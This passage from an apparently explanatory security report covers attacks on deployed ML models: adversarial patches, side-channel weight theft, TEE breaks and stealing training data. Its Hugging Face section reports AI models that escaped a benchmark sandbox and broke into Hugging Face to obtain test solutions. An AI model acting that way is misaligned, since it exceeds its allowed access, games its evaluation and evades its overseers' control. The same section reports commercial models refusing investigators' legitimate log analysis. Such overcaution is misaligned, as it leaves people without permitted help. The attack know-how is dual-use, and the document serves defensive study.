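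*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) assumes an attacker who has complete knowledge of one person detector, roughly as someone with Wyze's files would. It then tests whether the patches also work on detectors the attacker has not seen. The tests displayed the patches on a flat screen to make the results repeatable. A flat screen is easier for the attacker than a T-shirt, which creases as its wearer walks. Some attacks do not need the weights. In *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used physical patches against face detectors to which they had only black-box access.

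Performance outdoors is much less certain. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), volunteers wore patches while moving normally in front of a camera. The patches hid them, but worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres, and a camera above a driveway would normally first see a visitor from much farther away. *Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) tested patches in the physical world against YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, and its title reflects how hard it is to make them work there. Simulation can also mislead, because a patch may survive a digital change of hue but fail when coloured light makes a similar change in a real room.

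Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, a survey, add that success in a single frame may mean little in practice. Suppose a patch hides its wearer in 95 percent of frames and the camera checks 30 frames as the person walks past. If the frames were independent, the chance of staying hidden throughout would be

$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$$

or about 21 percent. With a patch that works in 99 percent of frames it would be 74 percent. Neighbouring frames are not independent, because the wearer's pose and distance change slowly, so the true chance is probably higher in both cases. Still, a patch with an impressive success rate on single photographs could easily fail against a camera that needs only one confident frame to send an alert.

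Night-time cameras are a further obstacle, since many use infrared. A pattern that fools a detector in visible light may do nothing on a thermal camera, which records heat. Researchers have made clothing that works on both, including a heated version that the wearer can switch on. Dela Cruz and colleagues regard defences as fragmented, because a method that stops one kind of patch on one camera often fails on another. They recommend combining several partial checks, such as flagging people who suddenly vanish from a track, or scenes where visible and thermal cameras give different results.

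### What makes monitoring difficult

These obstacles matter less to a burglar targeting one particular camera, because the patch only has to work on one model, along one path, on one night. The burglar can install an identical camera at the same height and rehearse the approach until it works. Rehearsal cannot reproduce conditions such as the weather or the owner's settings, but it removes much of the variation that made HiddenLayer's prints unreliable.

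A missed detection can also keep later protections from running. In the system described in a Wyze presentation (2024), when the model detects a person, a human reviewer checks the event and either dismisses it or triggers the alarm. If the model detects nobody, the reviewer receives nothing to check. People could not watch all the video instead, because Wyze handles 15,000 years' worth per month, according to the presentation, which would take 180,000 people watching one camera each around the clock. Wyze also runs models on its servers that might detect a person the camera's model missed, provided the camera uploads the video.

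The owner may never find out that an intruder has fooled the camera. If an intruder comes on one night in 1,000, a perfect detector would send only one more alert in nearly three years than a detector the intruder can fool. Walking past the camera to test it would not help, because a patch hides only the person who wears it and the camera would still report other people correctly. A stolen parcel might reveal the failure later, but an intruder who only looked around would leave no such sign.

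Consumer cameras are also hard to protect and keep updated. Kasimir Schulz of HiddenLayer told SC Media that they typically lack the computing power for robust AI, which also leaves little room for stronger protection of the stored model. Cameras stay in use for years, and Wyze's January 2024 fixes had to cover several generations of them. One customer replied to the list of fixes that the Video Doorbell Pro had last received an update in March 2023. Even a prompt fix protects only the cameras that install it, and HiddenLayer's own V3 Pro was out of date.

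Standard severity ratings can understate the danger of flaws in monitoring devices because they give a lower score when the attacker has to be near the device. This is part of why CVE-2024-37066 scored 6.8 out of 10. An attack with the same effects over the internet would score 9.8. The lower score is reasonable for a laptop in a locked office, but a person under surveillance is already near the camera, and so is anyone who captures a drone.

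### Nuclear safeguards cameras

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has to leave its cameras with the parties it inspects. It collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. The host can reach this equipment between inspections, possibly with help from a state's engineers. The Jerusalem Post reported that after sabotage at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj, Iran carried out its own "judicial and security checks" on the damaged cameras before it let the agency replace them. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran*, Iran also had cameras dismantled and withheld their recordings.

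The IAEA cannot physically prevent this, so much of its equipment is designed to make interference visible. Smartt and Gastelum (2015) explain in *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* that a seal is not enough, because it shows only whether someone opened the lid, and an intruder could drill through the side of the box. A tamper-indicating enclosure is a case that shows damage anywhere on its surface. The DCM-C5, a safeguards camera, has a case of anodised aluminium, whose thin outer layer reveals any cut. Optical fibres run through the walls of the case, and a cut fibre stops carrying light. But ordinary plant work can scratch these cases, electronic sensors need power, and a record of tampering is useful only if the intruder cannot erase it.

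Inside the case, the camera signs each image close to the sensor. An inspector can check the signature later to confirm which camera took the image and that nobody has changed it since, as Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues, in *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, describe. The IAEA's newer cameras use three layers of cryptographic protection and keep the sensor and keys in a secure core that reacts to tampering. Nearly all of this protects the recordings, and it would do much less for a model:

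| Protection | Effect on recordings | Effect on a model stored in the camera | Effect on an adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed images | Reveals altered or substituted files | None | None |
| Encrypted images | Stops outsiders viewing them | None | None |
| Seals and tamper-indicating enclosures | Reveal that someone has opened the camera | Reveal a possible theft but cannot reverse it | None |
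| Running the model elsewhere | None | Keeps the weights away from the host | Prevents rehearsal on the exact model |

An enclosure that reveals a theft would still be better than the Wyze camera, because inspectors would know they had to replace the model. But it might not detect a host who read the weights through a side channel without opening the case.

Signed video is coming to ordinary cameras. Sims reports in *Security Matters* that the camera-industry body ONVIF has released a signing method as open-source code. Signing will help people show that a video is genuine, but a camera would also sign video in which a burglar went undetected.

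The most effective way to protect a safeguards model is to keep it out of the camera. Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, review footage in Luxembourg. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a new tool that picks out the periods they should examine, and in one case cut 700 events over six months to 11. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) explains that each camera and area of interest gets its own model, made by adding a small yes-or-no classifier to a large pretrained model. A thief who took one classifier would therefore learn about only one view, whereas a single Wyze file describes every camera of that type. But if the pretrained part is public, a host could combine it with photographs of its own plant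 to train a good substitute, since it knows the scene better than the inspectors do.

Signatures also do not prevent what Baldwin and colleagues call tampering "before the lens". If someone puts a photograph of an empty room in front of the camera, the camera will sign the resulting image as genuine. They suggest placing cameras so that each can see another, or shining spots of light into the scene in an unpredictable pattern and checking that they appear in the images. Both measures can expose a fake scene, but neither would expose an adversarial patch on a real container, because the scene is live and the light falls on the patch as it would on any other surface.

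In *Deep Deception*, Farley and Katinas of Sandia National Laboratories attacked a model that recognised cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment. The model misclassified every altered image, and the changes were too small for a person to see. They wrote the report partly to warn the IAEA. However, they changed image files, and a host who did that to signed images would invalidate the signatures. To get the same result, the host would have to put something in front of the lens that still fooled the model after the camera had photographed it, and HiddenLayer's prints proved unreliable at that step. *Artificial Intelligence for Digital Security and Protections* (Sample and Eggers, 2020), a study for the US nuclear security agency, ranked no known attack on machine learning above standard cybersecurity risks.

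A successful patch could still keep an event out of the 11 that Euratom's inspectors are told to examine closely. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025) says that AI cannot replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about a state's compliance, but inspectors can judge only the footage they review. Occasional checks of footage that the model has dismissed would give them some chance of noticing a failure. If they later learn of a patch, signed recordings also allow them to search the old footage again with a better model, as long as the host has handed the footage over.

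## Weights read out of hardware and captured devices

Weights can also leak from the hardware that stores or processes them, even if the software never lets anyone open the file. These attacks rarely recover a whole model, so their usefulness depends on what an attacker can do with part of one.

### DeepSteal: a partial copy from shared memory

*DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) attacked a model running on the same computer as the attacker's program, as can happen when a cloud service puts several customers on one machine. The program had no special privileges and could not read the model's memory or see its outputs. The researchers assumed the attacker knew the model's architecture and had about 8 percent of its training data.

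The leak comes from a weakness in memory chips called Rowhammer. A chip stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Accessing one row many times in quick succession disturbs the rows beside it and can flip a weak cell from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Whether a weak cell flips depends on the bits directly above and below it. The attacker finds a weak cell in memory the attacker controls, gets the operating system to put some of the model's weights in the next row, and accesses the surrounding rows repeatedly. Whether the attacker's bit flips reveals the value of the model's bit next to it. The weights do not change, so nothing crashes.

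Each round reveals only the bits beside weak cells, so the attacker must then get the weights moved in memory and start again. On the test machine, a desktop computer with older DDR3 memory, only 0.017 percent of cells were weak, but 71 percent of the 4-kilobyte memory blocks contained at least one.

The main target was ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights of 8 bits each. After about 4,000 rounds, Rakin and colleagues had recovered more than 90 percent of the weights' first bits in almost every layer, and all eight bits of 55 to 63 percent of the weights. When they concentrated on first bits, each round took about four minutes instead of more than six, and they still recovered 92 percent of the first bits and 68 percent of the other bits.

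The first bit is the most useful because it gives the weight's sign. An 8-bit weight can take 256 values, from −128 to 127. The first bit narrows these to 128 consecutive values, and the second narrows them to 64. A weight that starts with 01, for example, lies between 64 and 127. The last bit alone also rules out half the values, but it shows only whether the weight is odd or even, so the remaining candidates span almost the whole range. The researchers therefore used a lower bit only when they had every bit above it.

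They then trained a substitute model on their small share of the data, using the leaked bits as a constraint:

$$\min_{W}\; L(W)+\lambda\sum_{l}\lVert W_l-W_l^{\mathrm{mid}}\rVert$$

$L(W)$ is the ordinary training loss, $W_l$ holds the weights in layer $l$, and $W_l^{\mathrm{mid}}$ holds the midpoints of the ranges that the leaked bits allow. $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pulls each weight towards its midpoint. Fully known weights stay fixed, and weights with no usable bits train freely. If a partly known weight leaves its range, training moves it back.

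An attack can work without the exact weights. The attack on the linear classifier with 1,000 inputs needed only most of the weights' signs, which the first bits provide.

Rakin and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10's small photographs. They built adversarial examples on each substitute with seven steps of PGD and gave them to the original model. The columns headed "under attack" show how often the original still answered correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

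| What the attacker had | Days of leaking | ResNet-18 substitute accuracy | ResNet-18 under attack | VGG-11 substitute accuracy | VGG-11 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | 0 | 72.68% | 62.58% | 70.9% | 62.08% |
| First bits, 1,500 rounds | 3.9 | 77.0% | 54.8% | 72.81% | 58.27% |
| First bits, 3,000 rounds | 7.8 | 85.39% | 12.49% | 77.24% | 37.6% |
| First bits, 4,000 rounds | 10.4 | 88.65% | 2.21% | 79.84% | 26.44% |
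| All usable bits, 4,000 rounds | 17.3 | 89.15% | 1.89% | 84.67% | 17.2% |
| The complete model | – | 93.16% | 0.0% | 89.96% | 4.63% |

The attack on ResNet-18 was almost as strong with about 92 percent of the first bits, or 11.5 percent of all the model's bits, as with the complete model. A third network, ResNet-34, gave similar results. The paper's headline accuracy of more than 90 percent comes from a separate comparison. In it, the substitute for ResNet-18 reached 90.02 percent, and the substitute for a larger network, Wide ResNet-28, reached 90.35 percent. Adversarial examples built on the Wide ResNet-28 substitute reduced the original network's accuracy to 0.16 percent.

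This is the best evidence that stealing part of a model can be enough to attack it, but success depends heavily on how much leaks. After 1,500 rounds the attacker had roughly half the first bits, which barely helped. The results also varied between tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the attack cut the original's accuracy to 6.61 percent, compared with 42.7 percent for an attacker who knew only the architecture. On larger photographs of German traffic signs, it cut accuracy only to 43.5 percent, compared with 4.32 percent for an attacker with the complete model. The traffic-sign substitute classified 99.57 percent of ordinary images correctly, so a copy can be accurate and still be poor for building attacks.

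The comparison with "architecture only" makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because an attacker limited to 8 percent of the data will train a poor substitute. Rakin and colleagues cite an earlier black-box attack that reduced ResNet-18 to 20.47 percent without any leaked bits. They also seem to have measured the leak only on ResNet-18 and assumed the same recovery rates for the other networks. VGG-11 has 132 million weights, 12 times as many as ResNet-18, so leaking the same share of them could take much longer than the table suggests.

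### Recovering a model from a processor's emissions

Edge devices seldom run untrusted programs, so attacks like DeepSteal suit them less well. But anyone who has the device can open it and, while it runs, measure side channels such as its radio emissions or the timing of its memory traffic.

These side channels can reveal the architecture. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, monitored the connections between an Nvidia graphics processor, its memory and the computer's main processor. They used only the addresses, times and amounts of data, so the method works even if the device encrypts the data. When they judged each operation separately, they misidentified about 30 percent. Designers tend to arrange layers in familiar sequences, so they did better with a technique from speech recognition that uses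 neighbouring words to work out an unclear one. Adversarial examples built with the recovered architecture produced a chosen wrong answer 75.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 to 25.5 percent without it.

Recovering the weights takes finer measurements. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered them from two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers with graphics processors used in robots, cameras and drones. They removed the cooling plate and held a probe beside components near the processor to record its emissions.

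A processor calculates a weighted sum one step at a time:

$$s_j=s_{j-1}+w_jx_j$$

Here $x_j$ is an input, $w_j$ is its weight and $s_j$ is the running total. When the new total replaces the old one, some of the stored bits flip, and each flip adds a little to the emissions. Going from 0101 to 0110, for instance, flips two bits. An attacker who knows the inputs and the previous total can try every possible value of $w_j$ and calculate how many bits would flip for each. After millions of runs with different inputs, the value whose calculated flip counts best match the recorded emissions is probably the right one. The attacker then moves on to $w_{j+1}$.

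The two boards gave these results:

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Time spent measuring | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time spent aligning the recordings | 1–2 days | 1 day |
| Analysis time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Numbers recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

According to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), the ten-day run produced about 15 million recordings. On the Orin Nano, the researchers stopped after the first layer because the processor adds four products at once in later layers. An attacker therefore has to guess four weights together, from about 4.3 billion combinations.

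The target, EfficientNet-B0, has millions of weights. Extracting a million of them at six minutes each would take more than 11 years on one computer, though the work is easy to divide among many. Horvath and colleagues thought extracting the full model was beyond their resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used better equipment to recover all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network on the Orin Nano, this time from the specialised circuits that most large models use. By modelling 32 parallel calculations together, they needed about 100,000 recordings for a typical weight. Combining several moments from each recording cut this to about 10,000 for one weight. They also detected leakage from a desktop graphics card running a small language model, from 100 centimetres away and through glass. This test was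 exploratory, but it matters because the earlier attacks needed a probe almost touching the chip.

### Doubts about recovering every layer

Recovering a network's first layer does not guarantee recovering the rest. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), three of whom worked on BarraCUDA, point out in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that earlier studies stopped after a layer or two and often attacked networks with random weights instead of trained ones. The BarraCUDA tests, for example, used an EfficientNet-B0 with random weights. Earlier studies also overlooked how an error in one weight could affect the recovery of later ones.

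Part of the difficulty comes from rounding. In the 16-bit format that many models use, the possible values between 8 and 16 are about 0.0078 apart. If the running total is 8, adding either 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so an attacker cannot tell which weight produced the addition. This happens more often as the processor adds more products, because the running total tends to grow. The method also depends on varied inputs, and deep layers receive less varied inputs than early ones.

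Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker who could measure the number of flipped bits perfectly. Recovering an encryption key from a standard cipher took fewer than ten recordings in this setting, while an exact copy of even a simple network could take more than 150,000. A copy that merely worked as well as the original was much easier:

| Network | Layers | Recordings for a working copy, with no noise |
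|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

The ResNet-18 attempt failed near the last layer after more than $5,000 of computing. When the researchers added noise at about the level of the BarraCUDA measurements, they recovered 33.9 percent of the weights in the first layer of a trained EfficientNet-B0 and 1.74 percent in the second, using 12.24 million recordings. The earlier remark about a well-funded state therefore looks optimistic, at least for this method. More recordings and better probes might not be enough, and Qaiss and colleagues expect a practical attack to need new techniques.

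The simulation also supports DeepSteal's main finding. Adversarial examples built on the copy of the small classifier made from 5,000 recordings worked as well against the original as those built with its exact weights. When the researchers kept only the recovered early layers and trained the rest on ordinary data, the resulting adversarial examples transferred better than those from a substitute trained from scratch. Someone attacking a real Jetson board would still have to recover those early layers despite the noise.

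### AI-guided drones recovered in Ukraine

Comiter warned in 2019 that a drone carrying a model could crash in enemy territory. Since 2025, Ukrainian investigators have repeatedly recovered Russian weapons with Nvidia's Jetson Orin computers inside. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* counts four families of weapon:

- In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency took apart a V2U attack drone and found a Jetson Orin on a carrier board from the Chinese company Leetop.
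- Weeks later a Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, wrote that the upgraded Shahed MS001 used one to recognise objects. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports that he also listed a thermal camera and a radio modem.
- In August 2026 the intelligence agency reported one in the wreckage of an S-71M cruise missile. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*, the markings identified it as the Orin NX with 16 gigabytes of memory, packaged as recently as October 2025.
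- The fourth is the Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced drone with fixed wings.

The Molniya drone is the best-documented example. On 6 July 2026 one hit a building beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. A New York Times investigation concluded that people had sent it towards the station but that onboard software had chosen the exact target, probably a propane tank. That month, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip was in a recovered Molniya. Nvidia later confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. It said it does not sell them in Russia and cannot track second-hand ones.

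The drone's modules had no encryption, so investigators could read the stored terrain pictures it used to navigate and the code listing the types of object it should attack. Katola (2026) also reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the object-recognition code was readable. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute concluded that the developers had trained the system in virtual reality to follow particular objects.

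None of these reports shows that anyone extracted the model's weights or used them to build adversarial examples. Extraction was probably possible, since a drone that recognises objects without a radio link has to carry its model, and the rest of the storage was readable. An army that had found a reliable way to fool the drones would have good reason to keep it secret. But this is inference, and the public evidence covers only the hardware, the terrain pictures and the code.

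Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have put up plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse drones' image recognition. This is a crude physical attack on the model that someone could devise without seeing the weights. With a working copy of the model, the defenders could test different arrangements of sheeting on the drone's software, much as HiddenLayer tested its printed pictures on a Wyze camera. The reports include no measurements of how well the sheeting works.

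### Secure boot, keys in the chip and erasure

Some standard hardware protections would have made the Molniya's storage much harder to read. With secure boot, the manufacturer permanently records a fingerprint of its signing key in the processor. When the device starts, the processor checks the signature on the first program before running it, that program checks the next, and so on. This stops someone who holds the device from replacing its software with a version that copies out the weights. Secure boot does not stop them from exploiting a flaw in the genuine software, such as the one in Wyze's handling of Wi-Fi names, because that software has a valid signature.

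Secure boot also doesn't hide files. To hide them, a device can encrypt its storage with a key that it derives from a secret inside the processor. Someone who removes the memory chip, as HiddenLayer did with a Wyze camera, would get only scrambled data. This improves on Cortex XDR and the Wyze cameras, which kept the key where an analyst could find it. If every device has its own secret, a key from one will not unlock another, but the model may still be the same on all of them. Nvidia offers secure boot and disk encryption for the Jetson Orin, but a developer has to set them up. The Molniya's files were therefore probably readable because of how its builders configured it, not because of a hardware limit.

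A device that protects a model can also erase its encryption key when it detects tampering. Payment terminals, for example, erase their keys if sensors and fine wires detect an attempt to open the case, and a battery keeps these working when the terminal is unplugged. Erasure is nearly instant because the device only has to erase a key of 16 or 32 bytes instead of overwriting a large file.

A drone could also receive its key just before launch and hold it only in memory that loses its contents without power. A crash that cut the power would soon erase the key, but a drone that landed intact with a charged battery would still have it. The same design would suit a security camera less well, because after every power cut the camera couldn't load its model until the owner supplied the key again. Sensitive tamper sensors cause a similar problem, since a false alarm disables a working device.

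None of this stops an attack like BarraCUDA, which measures the processor's emissions while it uses the decrypted weights. Horvath and colleagues suggest metal shielding, added noise, and processing the multiplications in a random order so that the attacker doesn't know which weight is in use at any moment. Another option, masking, combines the values with random numbers so that the emissions no longer match the real values. Masking slows the model down, which may be unacceptable in a drone or car that has to react quickly.

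### Splitting a model, and the ArrowMatch attack

A trusted execution environment would stop DeepSteal, as Rakin and colleagues acknowledge. Intel's version, SGX, encrypts data before it leaves the processor, so the bits beside the attacker's weak cell would be encrypted. But programs could take several times as long to run inside it, and on Windows it could protect only about 96 megabytes efficiently. VGG-11 would not fit, since its 132 million weights take up 132 megabytes even at 8 bits each. Newer server processors have far more protected memory, but on phones and small boards the protected area is usually still limited and cannot easily use the graphics processor, which does the arithmetic fastest.

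Developers therefore often split a large model. The protected area handles a small part of the calculation, and the ordinary graphics processor does the heavy multiplications with disguised weights. A simple disguise changes the order of the rows in each table of weights and multiplies every row by a secret number. The protected area stores the order and the numbers, so it can correct the results with little computation.

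ArrowMatch, an attack published in 2025, works because many private models started as public ones. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so each row of private weights still points in nearly the same direction as the public row it came from. Disguising the rows by multiplying them by positive numbers and reordering them doesn't change their directions, so an attacker can match them to the public rows by comparing directions.

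Suppose a public model contains the rows (3, 4) and (4, −3). Fine-tuning changes the first to (3.1, 4.0), and the disguise doubles it to (6.2, 8.0). The cosine between two rows identifies the original:

$$\cos\big((6.2,\,8.0),(3,\,4)\big)\approx 0.9999 \qquad \cos\big((6.2,\,8.0),(4,\,-3)\big)\approx 0.016$$

The disguised row is 2.024 times as long as the public one, so the attacker divides the disguised row by 2.024 and gets (3.06, 3.95), within about 1.3 percent of the private row. Rows in a real model have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and unrelated rows of that size are very unlikely to point in the same direction, so matching becomes easier as models grow.

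ArrowCloak, a defence from the same researchers as ArrowMatch, mixes the rows so that their directions change too. A developer could also keep the whole model in the protected area and accept the loss of speed. But as the attacks on phone apps showed, an attacker who knows which public model the developer started from already has a good substitute. Hiding the fine-tuned weights protects the changes the developer made to that model.

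### Physical attacks on protected servers

Large models usually run on servers, where Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell processors with trusted execution environments. A company can rent such a server and, in principle, does not have to trust the people who run it. Three attacks published in October 2025 undermined that promise for anyone who can open the machine:

| Attack | Protection it defeated | Approximate cost of equipment |
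|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | $50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 |

All three attacks use a small circuit board that the attacker inserts between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM's board redirects some of the traffic, which lets the attacker substitute one piece of encrypted data for another, while the other two boards record the traffic. The processors encrypt the same value at the same address identically every time, so an observer can tell when a value repeats and can work out secret values by watching the processor handle known ones.

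WireTap and TEE.fail used this to recover the keys a processor uses to prove to a remote customer that it is genuine and protected. Someone with such a key could make an ordinary computer pass the check. If a customer then sent that computer the key to an encrypted model, the attacker would get the weights without needing millions of measurements. TEE.fail also showed that this undermines the protected mode of Nvidia's server graphics processors, because that mode relies on the main processor's proof.

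Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist such attacks, since they require physical access to the server. Nvidia had responded similarly to BarraCUDA, acknowledging the findings and recommending that users prevent physical access. That advice is sensible for a guarded data centre, but the owner of a drone or doorbell camera cannot follow it. A company that rents a protected server must also still trust whoever controls physical access to it, although the protection remains useful against attacks over the network.

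## Stolen training data and the Hugging Face breach of 2026

A phone, camera or drone that runs a model holds its weights but not its training data, which normally stays on the developer's own servers or those of a hosting platform. Hugging Face is a widely used hosting platform where developers share models, datasets and Spaces, which are small web applications that run a model. In July 2026 an intruder entered Hugging Face's production systems through a dataset.

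### A dataset that ran code

When Hugging Face processes a dataset, a program called a worker loads the data by following the configuration that comes with it, which a stranger may have written. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in this step. The company later published a detailed timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes.

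One flaw involved HDF5, a file format for large collections of numbers. An HDF5 file can link to data stored in another file. The malicious dataset linked to files on the worker, and the loader returned their contents. This gave the intruder the worker's source code and the secrets and access tokens it was using. The other flaw involved a template, which is text with placeholders that a program fills in. The intruder put code in the template, and the loader ran it. The Wyze cameras had a similar weakness, which let the name of a Wi-Fi network run as a command.

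The intruder then took control of the machine running the worker and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services and server clusters. Over a weekend, it used them to enter several internal clusters. It sent the output of its commands back through Hugging Face's own programming interface and through datasets it had created for this purpose, which probably made the traffic harder to distinguish from ordinary use. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the intruder took between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour.

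Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but not which model it used. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to find and exploit software flaws, and had made them less likely to refuse such work. The models escaped from the isolated test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages. Both companies concluded that the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the benchmark's solutions, which they guessed might be stored there.

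Hugging Face detected the intrusion when its software for sorting security alerts, which uses a language model, linked several signals. The company then tried to analyse the intruder's log with commercial language models, but they refused because the log was full of real attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines, so it did not send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

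Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered any public model, dataset or Space, and it verified that its published software was clean. Its first disclosure left open whether the intruder had read customers' data. According to the later timeline, the intruder opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark called CyberGym. The intruder also read some operational records of searches. Copying leaves no mark on a file, so the count of five depends on how completely the company reconstructed the intruder's actions from logs, some of which came from an outside machine that the intruder had used as a base.

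The breach is not known to have led to any adversarial examples. The five datasets seem to have held hacking exercises and their solutions rather than a classifier's training examples, and neither company mentions any attempt to fool a model with them. The breach is relevant here because an intruder who wanted a private training set could look for a similar way in. A platform that stores many organisations' data also has to process files from strangers, and in this case one such file led to credentials for several internal clusters.

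### Notebooks, storage buckets and model registries

Many thefts would require only a valid password or access key, not an unknown software flaw. *Becoming the trainer*, by Hawkins, describes attacks that he and his colleagues at IBM X-Force Red have carried out on clients' systems in authorised tests. These systems train models and usually have four parts. Data scientists write and run code in notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. Rented cloud machines do the heavy computation. Storage buckets, which are folders on a cloud service, hold the files that training produces, including the weights. A model registry tracks the versions that are ready for use.

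| How the attack starts | What the attacker does next | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| A deceptive email leads to a data scientist's computer | Finds a readable password in a notebook | Model files from a registry that runs on MLflow, a common tool |
| An access token lies on a shared drive | Edits training code, which the training system later fetches and runs | Control of the training machine |
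| Amazon keys with administrator rights appear in a public GitHub account | Attaches a start-up script to a notebook | Full control of the notebook's machine |
| Amazon keys with read-only rights appear in a public GitLab account | Looks up the models and downloads them | Model files from a storage bucket |

A thief can copy data with a read-only key. An administrator might still hand out such keys freely because they prevent tampering.

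An attacker who controls a training machine can gain access to more than one model. Training code has to fetch its data, so the machine often holds credentials for the data store. Hawkins reports that these machines frequently keep such credentials in their settings, and that some also hold training data. Hugging Face's worker had the same weakness, since the code it ran could access the tokens the worker needed for its job. In both cases, an outsider who can change the code, or the configuration it reads, can use whatever access the machine has.

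Hawkins focuses more on stealing models than on stealing data, which he and Chris Thompson had covered in a January 2025 white paper. He gives no figures for how many clients' systems were vulnerable to each attack. He says attackers could use a stolen model to craft inputs that evade fraud detectors or malware classifiers, but he does not demonstrate this.

A thief who uses a valid account still leaves traces in the logs. Hawkins wrote a search for Amazon's logs that flags any account that lists the available models, looks up the details of one and downloads files, all within 24 hours. Data scientists might do the same in their normal work, so someone would have to check each result. The search also runs after the downloads, so the thief may already have the files.

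### Building an attack from stolen data

Suppose a thief has the examples and their labels but not the weights. The thief can build a substitute model and attack that instead:

1. Choose an architecture that suits the task. For pictures this might be a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image.
2. Train it on the stolen examples until it reproduces most of the stolen labels.
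3. Run PGD on this substitute, whose weights the thief now has.
4. Train a second substitute with another architecture, and keep only the altered inputs that fool both.
5. Submit those inputs to the real model.

The attacker doesn't use the owner's model until the last step. A thief with the training data can therefore work almost as privately as one with the weights, without the thousands of queries that a black-box attacker sends. The attack is less accurate than one using stolen weights, because the substitute model's gradient only approximates the target's.

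*Practical Black-Box Attacks* had already observed that the two gradients tend to agree in sign. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) turned this observation into a formula. It assumes that the change to the input is small enough for the target's loss to rise in a straight line. If the attacker may move the input by a total distance $\varepsilon$, and moves it in the direction of the substitute's gradient, the target's loss rises by

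$$\Delta L=\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta$$

Here $g$ is the target's gradient for that input, $\lVert g\rVert$ is its length, and $\theta$ is the angle between it and the substitute's gradient. An attacker who has the weights uses $g$ itself, so $\cos\theta$ equals 1. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box attack's effect that remains when the attacker uses the substitute's gradient instead.

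Suppose $\lVert g\rVert$ is 4, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, and the target makes a mistake once its loss has risen by 0.6. An attacker with the weights can raise the loss by 2.0. A substitute with a cosine of 0.4 raises it by 0.8, which is still enough, while one with a cosine of 0.2 raises it by only 0.4 and fails. A random direction in a picture with 150,528 inputs typically has a cosine of about 0.0026, so even a mediocre substitute helps an attacker far more than guessing.

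When the limit applies to each input separately, as it usually does with PGD, the surviving share becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{sgn}(\hat g_i)\,g_i}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

where $\hat g$ is the substitute's gradient. In the linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, a substitute with 900 correct signs keeps (900 − 100)/1,000, or 80 percent, which matches the fall of 0.4 instead of 0.5.

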